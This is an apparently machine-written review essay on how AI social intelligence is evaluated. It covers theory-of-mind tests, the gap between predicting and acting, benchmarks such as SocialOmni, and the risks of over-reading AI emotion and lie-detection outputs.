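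Small models without reasoning still have trouble with the basic task. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 openly available models 192 passages in which one character moves another's belongings. Each passage ends just before the location, as in "John thinks the book is in the…". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

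log odds = ln P(original place) − ln P(new place)

The result should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. By this standard, the models were right 56.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model was right 74.5% of the time. People were right 82.7% of the time. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Larger models did better, gaining about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, but even the largest were small by 2026 standards.

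The study also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence began "John thinks" than when it began "John looks in the". The verb "thinks" seems to imply that John is wrong. Because people's answers also depend partly on wording, a model's sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that it lacks theory of mind.

### Crediting understanding because it predicts behaviour

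Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend crediting machines with mental states, starting from the premise that nobody can observe another person's beliefs directly. When a woman runs towards a bus stop, onlookers assume that she wants to catch the bus, and can predict that she may wave to the driver. They don't first check whether her desire is "real", and Van Dijk and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argue that the assumption needs no justification beyond its usefulness for prediction.

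John Searle's Chinese room is a well-known objection to the idea that success shows understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rule book, without understanding them. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that a fluent speaker in the room would give the same answers, so nobody outside could tell the difference. In their view, the example relies on an unexplained notion of real understanding.

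The next premise is that the same standard applies to machines. People are justified in saying that a model knows or wants something if that helps them predict what it does. This premise is open to dispute because people rely on more than behaviour when they judge each other. They know from their own experience what it is like to hold a belief and to realise that somebody else's is different. Van Dijk and colleagues accept that this experience makes it clearer what a false-belief test measures in people than in a language model.

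Even if the premise is right, a model doesn't deserve credit for every high score. Someone who described GPT-4o as keeping track of what characters believe would have expected it to pass both versions of the GridToM task. The description "it answers as if the character missed the move" predicts its answers to the written and combined versions far better, so it is the better description by the standard of predictive value. Varied tests matter to this side of the debate because they can expose such a rule.

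Van Dijk and colleagues also allow scientists to set a stricter standard than everyday users do for attributing mental states to a model. A scientific theory has to fit with other accepted theories and with research that links mental states to brain activity. It may therefore be sensible for a user to say that a chatbot "thinks" the meeting is on Tuesday, but premature for a psychologist to include such a claim in a theory.

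### Predicting what people do and acting on it

People who expect an opponent to play rock will normally play paper. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that designers of theory-of-mind tests assume this link between prediction and action, and that it doesn't hold for language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to them, and most benchmarks measure only the literal kind.

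To measure the second, they had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against very simple opponents. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure is the average number of points a model loses per round compared with the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the score the best strategy would get in round t, and rₜ is the model's score in that round. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best strategy scores 1 every time. Choosing the three moves equally often scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1.

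| Player and opponent | Correct predictions | Regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program, opponent repeats one move | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B, opponent repeats one move | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, opponent repeats one move | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), opponent repeats one move | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
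| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), opponent's moves depend on the player's | 38.6% | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played hardly better than at random. Even when told the opponent's next move, Llama 3 still lost 0.24 points per round, three times as many as the simple program lost without that information. By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which reasons before answering, played very well against an opponent who repeated one move but predicted that opponent badly. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling, but it supports their claim that neither predicting well nor playing well guarantees the other.

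Riemer and colleagues' evidence is weaker on theory of mind. The simple program does well by learning from past moves, with no concept of a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by the problem it solves. But playing against an opponent who always plays rock doesn't require tracking false beliefs. A 2023 study that Hu and colleagues describe is more relevant: GPT-4 could follow characters' beliefs but had difficulty choosing actions based on them. All these models are old, and the DeepSeek result suggests that reasoning can close the gap in simple cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists a "knowing-doing gap" among the main criticisms of theory-of-mind tests, and *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark for functional theory of mind in agents that act in an environment.

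Riemer and colleagues concede that good predictions may be enough when a system only supplies information and a person decides what to do. Their criticism therefore applies much less to a classroom dashboard, which is such a system, than to a robot that decides when to interrupt.

### Comparing the computation

Hu and colleagues separate two questions about theory of mind: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. It would be right about every pair of numbers in the table but unable to multiply any others. They think much of the disagreement comes from mixing up the two questions. Both sides could be right, since researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly point to matching answers, while those who deny it use altered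 test items to argue that the computation is different.

Some researchers prefer to test the computation a model uses, and recommend tests that keep the principle the same but change the situation. In one benchmark, a model can learn from scenes in which a character crosses a bridge over a pit instead of walking around it. The test then shows a barrier with a hole in it. A model that has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort should expect the character to go through the hole.

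They also warn that companies can train a model on the examples it failed, which raises its scores without changing how it works. They therefore prefer open models that stay fixed during testing.

It is hard to judge whether a model's success shows understanding, mainly because psychologists don't agree on how people infer beliefs and intentions. People might reason backwards from an action, using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. They might imagine what they would do themselves, or infer a mental state directly from visible features. If people often rely on visible features, a model that uses shortcuts may resemble them more than its critics assume. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between scientists and engineers over what theory of mind is, and whether its causes in living beings matter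 for machines. They also suggest that AI perhaps shouldn't aim for human-like social intelligence.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem. De Haan and colleagues equate acting as if one had a skill with having it, but they accept Ullman's criticism because a model with a poor grasp of belief will eventually give answers that reveal this. For them, a difference in computation matters when it leads to different behaviour.

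### Observations that would count

Each position implies something that researchers could check, for example with new versions of the scene with Maya's keys:

| Claim about a model | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting it with a grasp of belief is justified | This description predicts its answers to unfamiliar scenes better than any simpler rule | A rule such as "names the first hiding place" predicts them better |
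| It uses beliefs to guide action | It tells Maya where the keys are if she missed the move, and doesn't bother if she saw it | It predicts where she will look, but treats her the same in both cases |
| It computes beliefs as people do | It makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, and changing its internal record of what Maya saw changes its answers as a new scene would | Its answers match people's until an irrelevant detail changes |

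Results like these could also shift the general debate. If models that passed varied question-and-answer tests nearly always acted on their predictions too, such tests would become good evidence of both prediction and action, which would undermine much of Riemer and colleagues' argument. But if models kept passing the tests and then failing in ways that would surprise anyone who credited them with understanding, van Dijk and colleagues' own standard would count against crediting them with it.

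Some philosophers hold that only living beings such as humans can have mental states, and that attributing them to a machine is a category mistake. No test result could change their minds, but they could still accept that one model predicts people's behaviour better than another.

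## Observing an interaction and taking part in one

In a live exchange, unlike with a recording, the system's actions change what the other person does next, and the system has to deal with the result. Most of the tests described so far use recordings or written stories, so applying their scores to live conversation requires a large extrapolation in Kane's sense.

### A student's silence

Suppose an AI tutor asks a student why ice floats, and the student says nothing for six seconds. *Make Silence Speak for Itself* (2025) notes that silence in class can mean several things, including reflection, a preference for listening, social anxiety and lack of interest, and that teachers often can't tell which. Suppose the tutor's model correctly infers that the student is thinking.

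The tutor still has to decide what to do. If the student is close to an answer, it should wait. If the student has already failed twice and is still making the same mistake in reasoning, a hint would probably help more. Research summarised in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) suggests that help should become more specific after failed attempts. If the student has just asked for time alone, the tutor should probably stay quiet. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), a study of children solving programming tasks with a live AI tutor, 54 of the children's 1,216 spoken prompts were requests to pause the tutor or work alone, and the children interrupted it 220 times.

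The tutor can also respond well without knowing whether the student is thinking or lost. It can ask, "Would you like a hint or more time?" The question suits both cases, and the answer may reveal which one it was. A model judging a recording can't ask the student. The drawback of asking is that it interrupts a student who was thinking.

### Roles and evaluations in the reviewed papers

Liu and colleagues sorted the systems in their review by the part they play in an interaction:

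| Role | What the system does | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Analyses behaviour, usually afterwards | 57.39% | 101 |
| Passive responder | Responds when addressed, for example by answering questions | 22.73% | 40 |
| Active participant | Steers the interaction, gives instructions or sets goals | 19.89% | 35 |

A robot or virtual character isn't necessarily an active participant. The review counts 67 papers with a physical or virtual agent, so in at least 32 of them the agent has one of the other two roles.

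Ten of the 176 papers report no evaluation. Another 89 report only tests of the system, which typically compare its output with reference answers. Four report only people's assessments, and 73 report both. Surveys appear in 34.6% of the papers and interviews in 19.3%.

Liu and colleagues call human-centred assessment "rare", which seems too strong when 77 papers (44%) included some form of human evaluation. They also stress that only 2.2% relied on human evaluation alone, but leaving out the technical test does not make a study better, and it matters more what the human evaluations measured.

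The studies measured usability, effects on people, and users' impressions of the system. Usability measures included a standard questionnaire called the System Usability Scale. Measures of effects on people included learning gain, the difference between a student's test scores before and after using the system. Measures of impressions included whether users found the system likeable, trustworthy or empathic. For example, researchers used a scale of perceived robot empathy to evaluate a robot for autistic adolescents with anxiety.

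None of these directly tests whether the system understood anyone correctly. A student may learn a lot from a tutor that regularly mistakes concentration for boredom if its explanations are good.

### What a rating of empathy measures

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their brother has stopped speaking to them, and it replies, "That sounds really painful, and it makes sense that you feel this way." The reply fits whether the user is sad, angry or ashamed, so the user may give it the top rating for empathy even if the chatbot inferred sadness and the user felt ashamed.

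Several studies show that ratings depend on things other than accuracy. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies from three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and those from people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71, although the models' replies tended to follow a template. *Watching AI Think* (2026) varied the "thinking" text a chatbot displayed. Emotionally supportive text raised its average empathy score to 55.6, from 45.8 with no such text. A display like this can make a system seem more empathic without improving its inferences.

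Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), which had 931 participants, differences between raters accounted for about 27% of the variation in ratings of cognitive empathy, and differences between texts for about 22%. People with a more positive attitude to AI gave higher ratings.

Users' ratings of a reply do not necessarily show whether the system inferred their feelings correctly. Users know how they feel and would probably mark down a reply that named the wrong feeling, but a vague reply gives them nothing to correct. Only the user's self-report could show whether the inference was right. Psychologists call this kind of correctness empathic accuracy and distinguish it from seeming empathic.

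Users can give a system a high rating without thinking it has empathy. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation.

The impression is the right thing to measure when the aim is for someone to feel heard, as with a companion for lonely people. The rating should then come from the person who received the reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes a dataset in which people who had shared a personal problem rated how heard a response made them feel, and 1,449 others later estimated how understood it would make that person feel. Only the first group reported their own impression. Impressions are also worth measuring as a risk, since Liu and colleagues warn that an agent's warmth can make wrong advice more credible.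 But if a therapist relies on the system's account of a patient, the patient's impression can't replace checking whether the account is correct.

Researchers can measure users' behaviour as well as their opinions. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 289 examples of how listeners paced their responses in ten counselling videos. They identified four uses of silence, such as a long pause when someone is very upset, and found that listeners replied immediately to requests for information. They then built a text chatbot that adjusted its pace to match. In an experiment with 50 people, users found it more human-like than a chatbot with a fixed pace, and disclosed more about themselves.

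People's greater disclosure is evidence that the pacing affected them, but not that the chatbot paused at the right moments. Varying the delays might have been enough to make the chatbot seem more human. A third version with the same delays in random order would test this.

### SocialOmni

*SocialOmni*, a benchmark that Xie, Huang and colleagues first released in March 2026, tests three decisions that people make in conversation. It uses clips of 10 to 30 seconds from sources such as talk shows, interviews, films and everyday conversations.

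- **Who:** In 2,000 questions, the model identifies who is speaking and what they say. The four options combine the right or wrong speaker with the right or wrong words.
- **When:** In 200 other questions, the clip stops at a chosen moment, and the model decides whether a particular person should start speaking. The correct answer is yes in 128 cases.
- **How:** If the model correctly answers yes, it writes that person's next line. Three language models score the line from 0 to 100, using a human-written continuation as a reference.

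The combined score multiplies the average quality of a model's replies by the share of the 128 openings it took. GPT-4o's replies averaged 76.5, but it took only 30.5% of the openings, so its combined score was 23.3. The team also had every model reply at all 128 openings, whether or not it would have chosen to speak. These are the results for six of the 11 models:

| Model | Input | Who | When | Reply quality at all openings | Openings taken | Combined score |
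|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | Video and sound | 74.7% | 58.0% | 44.5 | 63.3% | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | Video and sound | 67.7% | 56.0% | 67.8 | 46.9% | 30.4 |
| OmniVinci | Video and sound | 29.8% | 64.5% | 40.8 | 70.3% | 27.1 |
| VITA-1.5 | Video and sound | 32.1% | 65.5% | 48.4 | 88.3% | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | Transcript and frames | 35.1% | 50.5% | 77.2 | 30.5% | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Frames, no sound | 48.1% | 49.5% | 13.9 | 34.4% | 6.1 |

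The Gemini models received no sound, so their low scores are not a fair measure of what they can do. All 11 models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

The timing results are poor. A program that always answered yes would be right 64% of the time, and only VITA-1.5 and OmniVinci did better. A rule that answered yes after any half-second pause scored 63.5%. VITA-1.5 came first partly because it nearly always answered yes, which the combined score does not penalize. It answered yes at 54 of the 72 moments when the person should have stayed quiet.

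VITA-1.5's lead in the combined score also depends on the judges. Three people rated 200 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. They gave VITA-1.5's replies an average of 10.9, while the language-model judges gave an average of 41.7. For the other nine models checked, the two averages were within nine points of each other. If the human average held for all VITA-1.5's replies, its combined score would be about 9.6, well below the 28.8 that Qwen3-Omni-Thinking would get on the same basis. The human average comes from only 29 replies, but a gap that large makes it hard to call VITA-1.5 the best participant.

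Models that perceived an interaction well did not reliably take part in it well. Qwen3-Omni was the best at identifying speakers (the "who" questions) but not at timing ("when") or replies, and GPT-4o wrote the best replies despite doing badly on the "who" questions. Across the six models that received video and sound directly, the rank correlation of "who" scores is about −0.03 with "when" scores and 0.6 with reply quality. With so few models, even the correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

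One likely reason is that the tasks require different information. GPT-4o's replies scored 79.0 with only the transcript and 26.1 with only the frames. Qwen3-Omni did better with sound alone (59.5) than with sound and video (44.5). Good replies seem to have depended mainly on what people had said, so these scores are weak evidence that a model can respond to a glance or a gesture.

Other benchmarks also suggest that timing is hard. In PsycheMME, people had their largest lead over models on timing. In *EgoSocial* (2025), which has 13,500 questions about first-person video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 14.4% on judging when an assistant should step in.

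SocialOmni comes closer to testing participation than most benchmarks, but the clip ends before anyone can react to the model's line. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recover from an interruption or adapt over several turns.

### Robots' social errors

Recordings of robots at least show what happened after a machine acted. For the *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 403 videos of people with Jibo, a small tabletop robot. Three annotators marked moments when the robot acted in a socially competent way or made an error. For each error, they gave a reason and a better action. In one video, the user leaves the room and the robot continues with face recognition when it should have waited.

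The team tested 18 models and compared them with people doing the same tasks:

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a moment as an error, competent behaviour or neither | 32% | 57% |
| Decide whether the robot made an error | 55% | 77% |
| Choose the reason for an error from five options | 55% | 63% |
| Choose what the robot should have done from five options | 48% | 54% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier. They had the most trouble noticing that something had gone wrong. The last row is harder to interpret because people chose the reference answer only 54% of the time. The wrong options were corrections for other incidents, and some may also have been reasonable for the incident being tested.

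In October 2026, Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, used the same dataset to test Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model specialised for robots. They compared it with the published results for GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model:

| Model | Input | Error, competent or neither | Identifying the social attribute involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Transcript | 26% | 41% |
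| Gemini Robotics-ER | Transcript | 29.6% | 38.2% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER | Transcript and one frame | 31.1% | 34.2% |

The attributes include emotion, engagement and the user's intention. Weiner and Korpan suggest that the specialised model may be better at judgements based on the visible course of a conversation and worse at judging people's inner states. The test is too small to support this hypothesis, though it is reasonable. With transcripts alone, the models differ by only about three or four points on each task. When Weiner and Korpan checked their software by running GPT-4o-mini on 25 samples, they accepted a result within six points of the published one, a margin larger than either difference. The main comparison used only one of the dataset's three parts. The models also come from different companies, so specialisation may have nothing to do with the results. An additional comparison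 with video covered five interactions.

On the first task, random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, so neither model did well. Weiner and Korpan point out that if a fleet of robots used the same model, they could all make the same mistake about a person.

### Testing what systems do

Liu and colleagues want benchmarks for "doing, not naming", in which a system has to, for instance, calm a conflict or give an empathetic response. That makes sense for systems that act, but naming is the job of the 101 observers, so researchers should test whether their labels are right and what people do with them. Liu and colleagues also leave open how to score a system's actions. If people rate how empathetic a response seems, the test again measures impressions.

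Scoring is difficult because a social situation seldom has only one right response. SocialOmni's instructions to the judges allow for good replies that differ from the reference, but the judges still relied heavily on the reference. When they had it, they almost always scored genuine continuations above shuffled ones (0.99, where 0.5 is chance). Without it, they did little better than chance (0.53), so they can't yet replace an answer key.

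Another approach is to score the outcome of the interaction. *StudentBench* (2026) compares 12 AI tutors with human tutors by how much students improve on material for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. A tutor can say anything that helps the student learn. Six of the AI tutors produced gains statistically equivalent to those from human tutoring. But an overall gain doesn't show which of a tutor's moves helped, or whether social skill contributed. Tutors also differed in speed, with reply times from 1.9 to 31 seconds, and students sent more messages to the faster ones.

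To judge individual moves, researchers can estimate how likely a student is to get unstuck after each one. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* treats this as a probability that changes over time:

P(unstuck at turn t | still stuck before t, tutor's last move was m)

For the silent student, waiting might have the highest probability at the first turn, and giving a hint might have the highest at the third. If tutors give the most hints to the students who are struggling most, these estimates can make hints look less useful than they are. Having the tutor choose at random between reasonable moves would avoid this.

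A model may act differently each time it takes part in an interaction, which makes results hard to repeat. *EnactToM* places several AI agents in a simulated home, where each has private information and can send only a limited number of messages. A computer checks whether they achieved the goal, such as getting an object to the right place, so any successful route counts. Each task runs three times. Gemini-Pro succeeded at least once on 62.5% of the standard tasks, but all three times on only 12.5%.

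None of the seven models succeeded three times in a row on any hard task, even though Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about what other agents knew. This is weaker evidence than it seems that models know more than they can act on, because the developers generated the hard tasks largely from examples that models had failed. The gap was reversed on the standard tasks, where Gemini-Pro achieved the goal in 39.2% of runs but answered only 27.5% of the questions. The other agents were programs, and people may be harder or easier to work with.

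Testing a system with simulated people is cheaper than testing it with real ones. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026), a language model plays a student who shows facial expressions but rarely speaks, and reviewers choose the better of two replies from the tutor. The test does not require a single right reply, and researchers can repeat it as often as they like. But the simulated student is quiet because its instructions require it to be, and they also allow it to stay confused whatever the tutor does. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) found that real tutors asked more questions than simulated ones and that turn length varied more in real sessions. Simulations are therefore better suited to finding faults before a trial with real people than to replacing that trial.

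When real people take part, software can easily measure some of their behaviour in every session. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) found that language learners took 0.61 seconds to start speaking after an AI's turn, compared with 0.32 seconds after a person's. They also spoke for 37% of the session with the AI and 48% with a person. Such figures need interpretation, since a longer delay could mean confusion or just that the AI had said a lot. But collecting them over weeks or months would show whether people's behaviour changed.

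Liu and colleagues are right to call for longer studies, because a first session can't show whether a system remembers someone's preferences or becomes irritating. Such studies are feasible, because the SHREC videos come from deployments that lasted about a month. But commercial models can become unavailable before anyone repeats the work, which is why Weiner and Korpan couldn't rerun the Gemini models that Lee and colleagues had tested. An open model would avoid this problem. Researchers can also save the recordings and test later models on them, but they can't find out how people would have responded if the system had acted differently.

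## Treating a model's output as a fact about a person

A recruiter reads in a software report on a video interview that the applicant was "evasive" about why she left her last job. If the recruiter concludes from this that the applicant has something to hide, the recruiter is over-reading the report. Over-reading means treating a model's output as stronger evidence about a person's inner state or character than tests of the model justify. It can happen even if the model made no mistake, since "evasive" may fairly describe how the answer sounded.

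### Four kinds of over-reading

One kind of inference goes from an expression to a feeling. For example, a recruiter might conclude that an applicant was anxious because she paused and looked away. But a model can match observers' labels well and still be wrong about what people report feeling.

Another inference is from a single moment to a lasting trait, as when someone concludes from one evasive answer that the applicant is an evasive person. Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What People Choose Not to Say*, labelled how speakers handled information in 29,480 short clips. Speakers were evasive in 3.6% of the clips from films, but in 41.6% of those from Werewolf, a game in which players hide their roles and try to expose each other. The game rewards evasion, so an evasive answer there is very poor evidence about the player's character. Bian and colleagues warn that their labels don't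 describe stable traits.

A third kind goes from a group average to an individual. Suppose liars pause for 1.2 seconds on average before answering and honest people for 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. A large study would easily detect the difference. But if pauses follow a normal distribution, the chance that a random liar pauses longer than a random honest person is only

Φ(0.2 / (0.5 × √2)) ≈ 0.61

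where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. Researchers call this probability the area under the curve, or AUC. At 0.5 a cue is useless, and at 1 it separates the groups perfectly. A cue with an AUC of 0.61 can support a published finding and still be almost no help in judging one applicant.

People can also mistake a fluent explanation for a well-founded one. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a lie detector that writes a short report listing visual cues, vocal cues, its reasoning and a verdict. They call the reports auditable because an investigator can look for the cues in the recording. But confirming that a man hesitated and touched his face doesn't show that these are signs of lying. On three established datasets the verdicts were right 61% to 73% of the time, and the remaining reports gave reasons for a wrong verdict.

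### When few people are lying

Even a fairly accurate lie detector can be wrong in most of its accusations. Suppose one is right 70% of the time about liars and 70% of the time about honest people. An insurer uses it on 1,000 claimants, of whom 5% are lying:

| | Accused | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Honest | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The probability that an accused claimant is lying is

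(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.035 / 0.320 ≈ 0.11

The accusation roughly doubles the probability that the claimant is lying, from 5% to 11%, so the insurer should still think the claimant is probably honest. An investigator who treats "70% accurate" as "70% likely to be lying" overstates the probability by a factor of more than six.

The two figures would be equal if half the claimants were lying, and many test collections contain about as many lies as truths. If 5% were lying, the detector would have to classify 95% of liars and 95% of truth-tellers correctly for half the people it flagged to be lying. Running it twice on the same person might not help much, because an honest person who naturally takes long pauses could trigger it both times.

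### Language models as lie detectors

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. The studies varied the type and length of the conversation, the share of lies, and whether the model received video with sound or sound alone. Giving the model different personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference.

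*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) describes a study in which the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It caught most liars because it judged most people to be lying. The average of the two figures is 52.7%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If 5% of an insurer's claimants were lying, the model would accuse about 81% of all claimants, and only 5.3% of those accusations would be correct, compared with 5% if the insurer accused claimants at random.

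The bias also depended on the topic. The model judged more than three quarters of the people questioned about cheating to be liars, but it judged 71.7% of statements about friends to be true. Its accuracy was highest on the statements about friends, at 57.7%. On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of lies was realistic, because few people were lying and the model suspected most of them.

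Newer models than Gemini 1.5 Flash also have trouble telling truths from lies in written statements. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models believed statements less readily than other models did, but more readily than people did. Several did well on truths and poorly on lies, the opposite of the problem in the cheating interviews.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), Markowitz and Levine had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, make 39,200 judgements of 700 texts. The texts included hotel reviews, court testimony and interview transcripts. Each prompt gave the core principles of one of seven theories of deception, and half of the runs added passages from the theory's main publications. The passages made no difference to accuracy, which averaged 54.6% overall.

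The choice of theory changed the models' bias far more than their accuracy. According to one theory, honest people offer details that somebody could check, and models given its principles judged 32.2% of the texts truthful. They judged 88.1% truthful when given the principles of another theory, according to which most communication is honest and people believe each other by default. Accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8% for all seven theories. A company could therefore make a lie detector label far more or far fewer statements as lies by rewording its instructions, with little change in how often the detector was wrong.

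In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested whether facial movements and tone of voice help on recordings of court testimony, which Bian and colleagues also used. The table compares their results with those of Huang and colleagues. The last column gives the score of a program that always chooses the more common answer.

| Study | Model and input | Recordings | Accuracy | Always the same answer |
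|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miah and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, video only | Court testimony | 51.2% | 50.4% |
| Miah and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, video and transcript | Court testimony | 63.6% | 50.4% |
| Bian and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni, video and sound | Court testimony | 52.9% | 50.4% |
| Bian and colleagues | The same, after training on their clips and on other court testimony | Court testimony | 68.6% | 50.4% |
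| Huang and colleagues | DecepGPT, trained on similar clips | Stories told on a game show | 73.2% | 53.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | DecepGPT, trained on other datasets | Average of three datasets | 60.1% | 51% |
| Huang and colleagues | DecepGPT, trained on the same country | *To Tell the Truth* | 62.6% | 66.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | DecepGPT, trained on another country | *To Tell the Truth* | 57.7% | 66.7% |

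In the television show *To Tell the Truth*, one contestant really has a certain profession and two impostors claim to have it, so two thirds of the contestants are lying. Huang and colleagues describe their cross-country results as strong generalisation, but if the test clips had the same proportion of liars, a program that labelled everyone a liar would have been more accurate than their system in all four countries.

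The court results also need caution. With only 121 clips, the margin of error is about eight points either way. Testimony counts as a lie if the court found the defendant guilty, and as the truth if it didn't or if the person was later exonerated. If a jury was wrong, the label is probably wrong too. Miah and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the images alone, and it scored 82.1% on the court clips but only 54.1% on a controlled set of people describing someone they liked or disliked. The researchers know who lied in the controlled set because they told those people to lie. The higher score on the court clips may be due to peculiarities of the recordings, which show only 56 people.

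Bian and colleagues' own benchmark requires finer distinctions than truth or lie. Models must label a speaker as disclosing everything, withholding something, letting something slip, making something up, evading a question or hitting back at a challenge. The software agents that assigned the correct labels had access to the whole film or game, but the model receives only a clip of up to 12 seconds. In one clip, from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell that should interest him. The correct label is "withholding", because she leaves out what it is and why it matters, but nobody could reliably tell that from the clip.

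Qwen3-Omni chose the right strategy for 25.8% of the clips, less than the 30.4% it would have scored by always answering "disclosing everything". Training raised its score to 52.7%, but the trained model found none of the 187 slips and only 16.3% of the cases of withholding. It's hard to know how much better a model could do, because nobody tested people on the clips alone. The model returns a one-word answer whether or not the clip contains enough evidence for one, which creates a risk of over-reading.

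### How people respond to wrong readings

Wrong readings would do less damage if people noticed them. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) tested whether people do, using the "E-meter", a gauge on a web page that supposedly measured how positive or negative someone's writing was. As twelve people wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, the needle moved up or down at random with each word of more than four letters and drifted in one direction over time.

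The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Some people tested it by typing happy or sad words and still believed in it afterwards. Others excused its mistakes. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Three seemed to think it had detected their real feelings behind what they had written.

Springer and colleagues call this a small pilot, and with 12 people the median means little. The drift would also have matched some people's moods by chance, so not everyone who rated the meter as accurate was gullible. A comparison with a working meter would have shown how much of the trust came from the label "algorithm". Still, several users deferred to a random number generator about their own moods, which they were in the best position to judge. Springer and colleagues describe similar reactions to KnowMe, an earlier program that inferred personality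 from social media posts. Users hesitated to correct its descriptions of them even when they disagreed.

Explaining how a system works doesn't reliably stop people from treating its output as a fact about a person. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) made a working emotion detector more transparent, and some users thought it more accurate while others thought it less accurate.

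People may be harder to convince when the output accuses someone else. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge statements about events such as car accidents and surgery. Each statement came with a verdict from a made-up AI, which was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. When the AI called a statement a lie, people's own ratings were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement true, their ratings were only 5 points closer to "lie".

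People moved further from an accusation the more confident it was. The scale could explain part of this, since a rating near one end leaves room to move in only one direction. But the same limit applies to confident verdicts of "truthful", and the size of people's disagreement with those didn't grow with confidence.

This resistance made people less accurate. The better AI had an AUC of 0.90 alone, while people using it reached 0.76. With the poor AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI alone scored 0.54, not a significant difference. So a human reviewer can block false accusations but may also discard correct ones. Adding a reviewer doesn't automatically correct a model's errors.

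Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and others in which people who asked to see a lie-detection algorithm's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown the predictions automatically. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), the algorithm was 67% accurate, but participants never saw that figure. An employer that buys a lie detector has also asked for its predictions, so it may also be more likely to follow its accusations. But the participants who asked may already have been more suspicious, in which case the tool gave them a reason to act on existing doubts.

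### From output to harm in three settings

Liu and colleagues warn of serious harm when people use these systems in sensitive settings, but they mostly describe what could happen. It helps to trace how each harm would come about and note which steps lack evidence.

In mental healthcare, they predict that misread non-verbal cues could lead to dangerous clinical responses and worsen existing inequities. Suppose a patient describes a terrible week in a flat voice, and the software summarises the session as "calm". The therapist reads the summary, asks fewer questions about risk, and misses that the patient is getting worse. There is good evidence that software can misread a voice, since speech models have failed to predict how calm or excited speakers said they felt. Springer and colleagues also cite research in which false feedback about stress affected how stressful people found a difficult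 task, so a wrong reading might affect the patient directly. The missed decline remains a prediction, and the documented failure of Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, did not involve reading a face or a voice.

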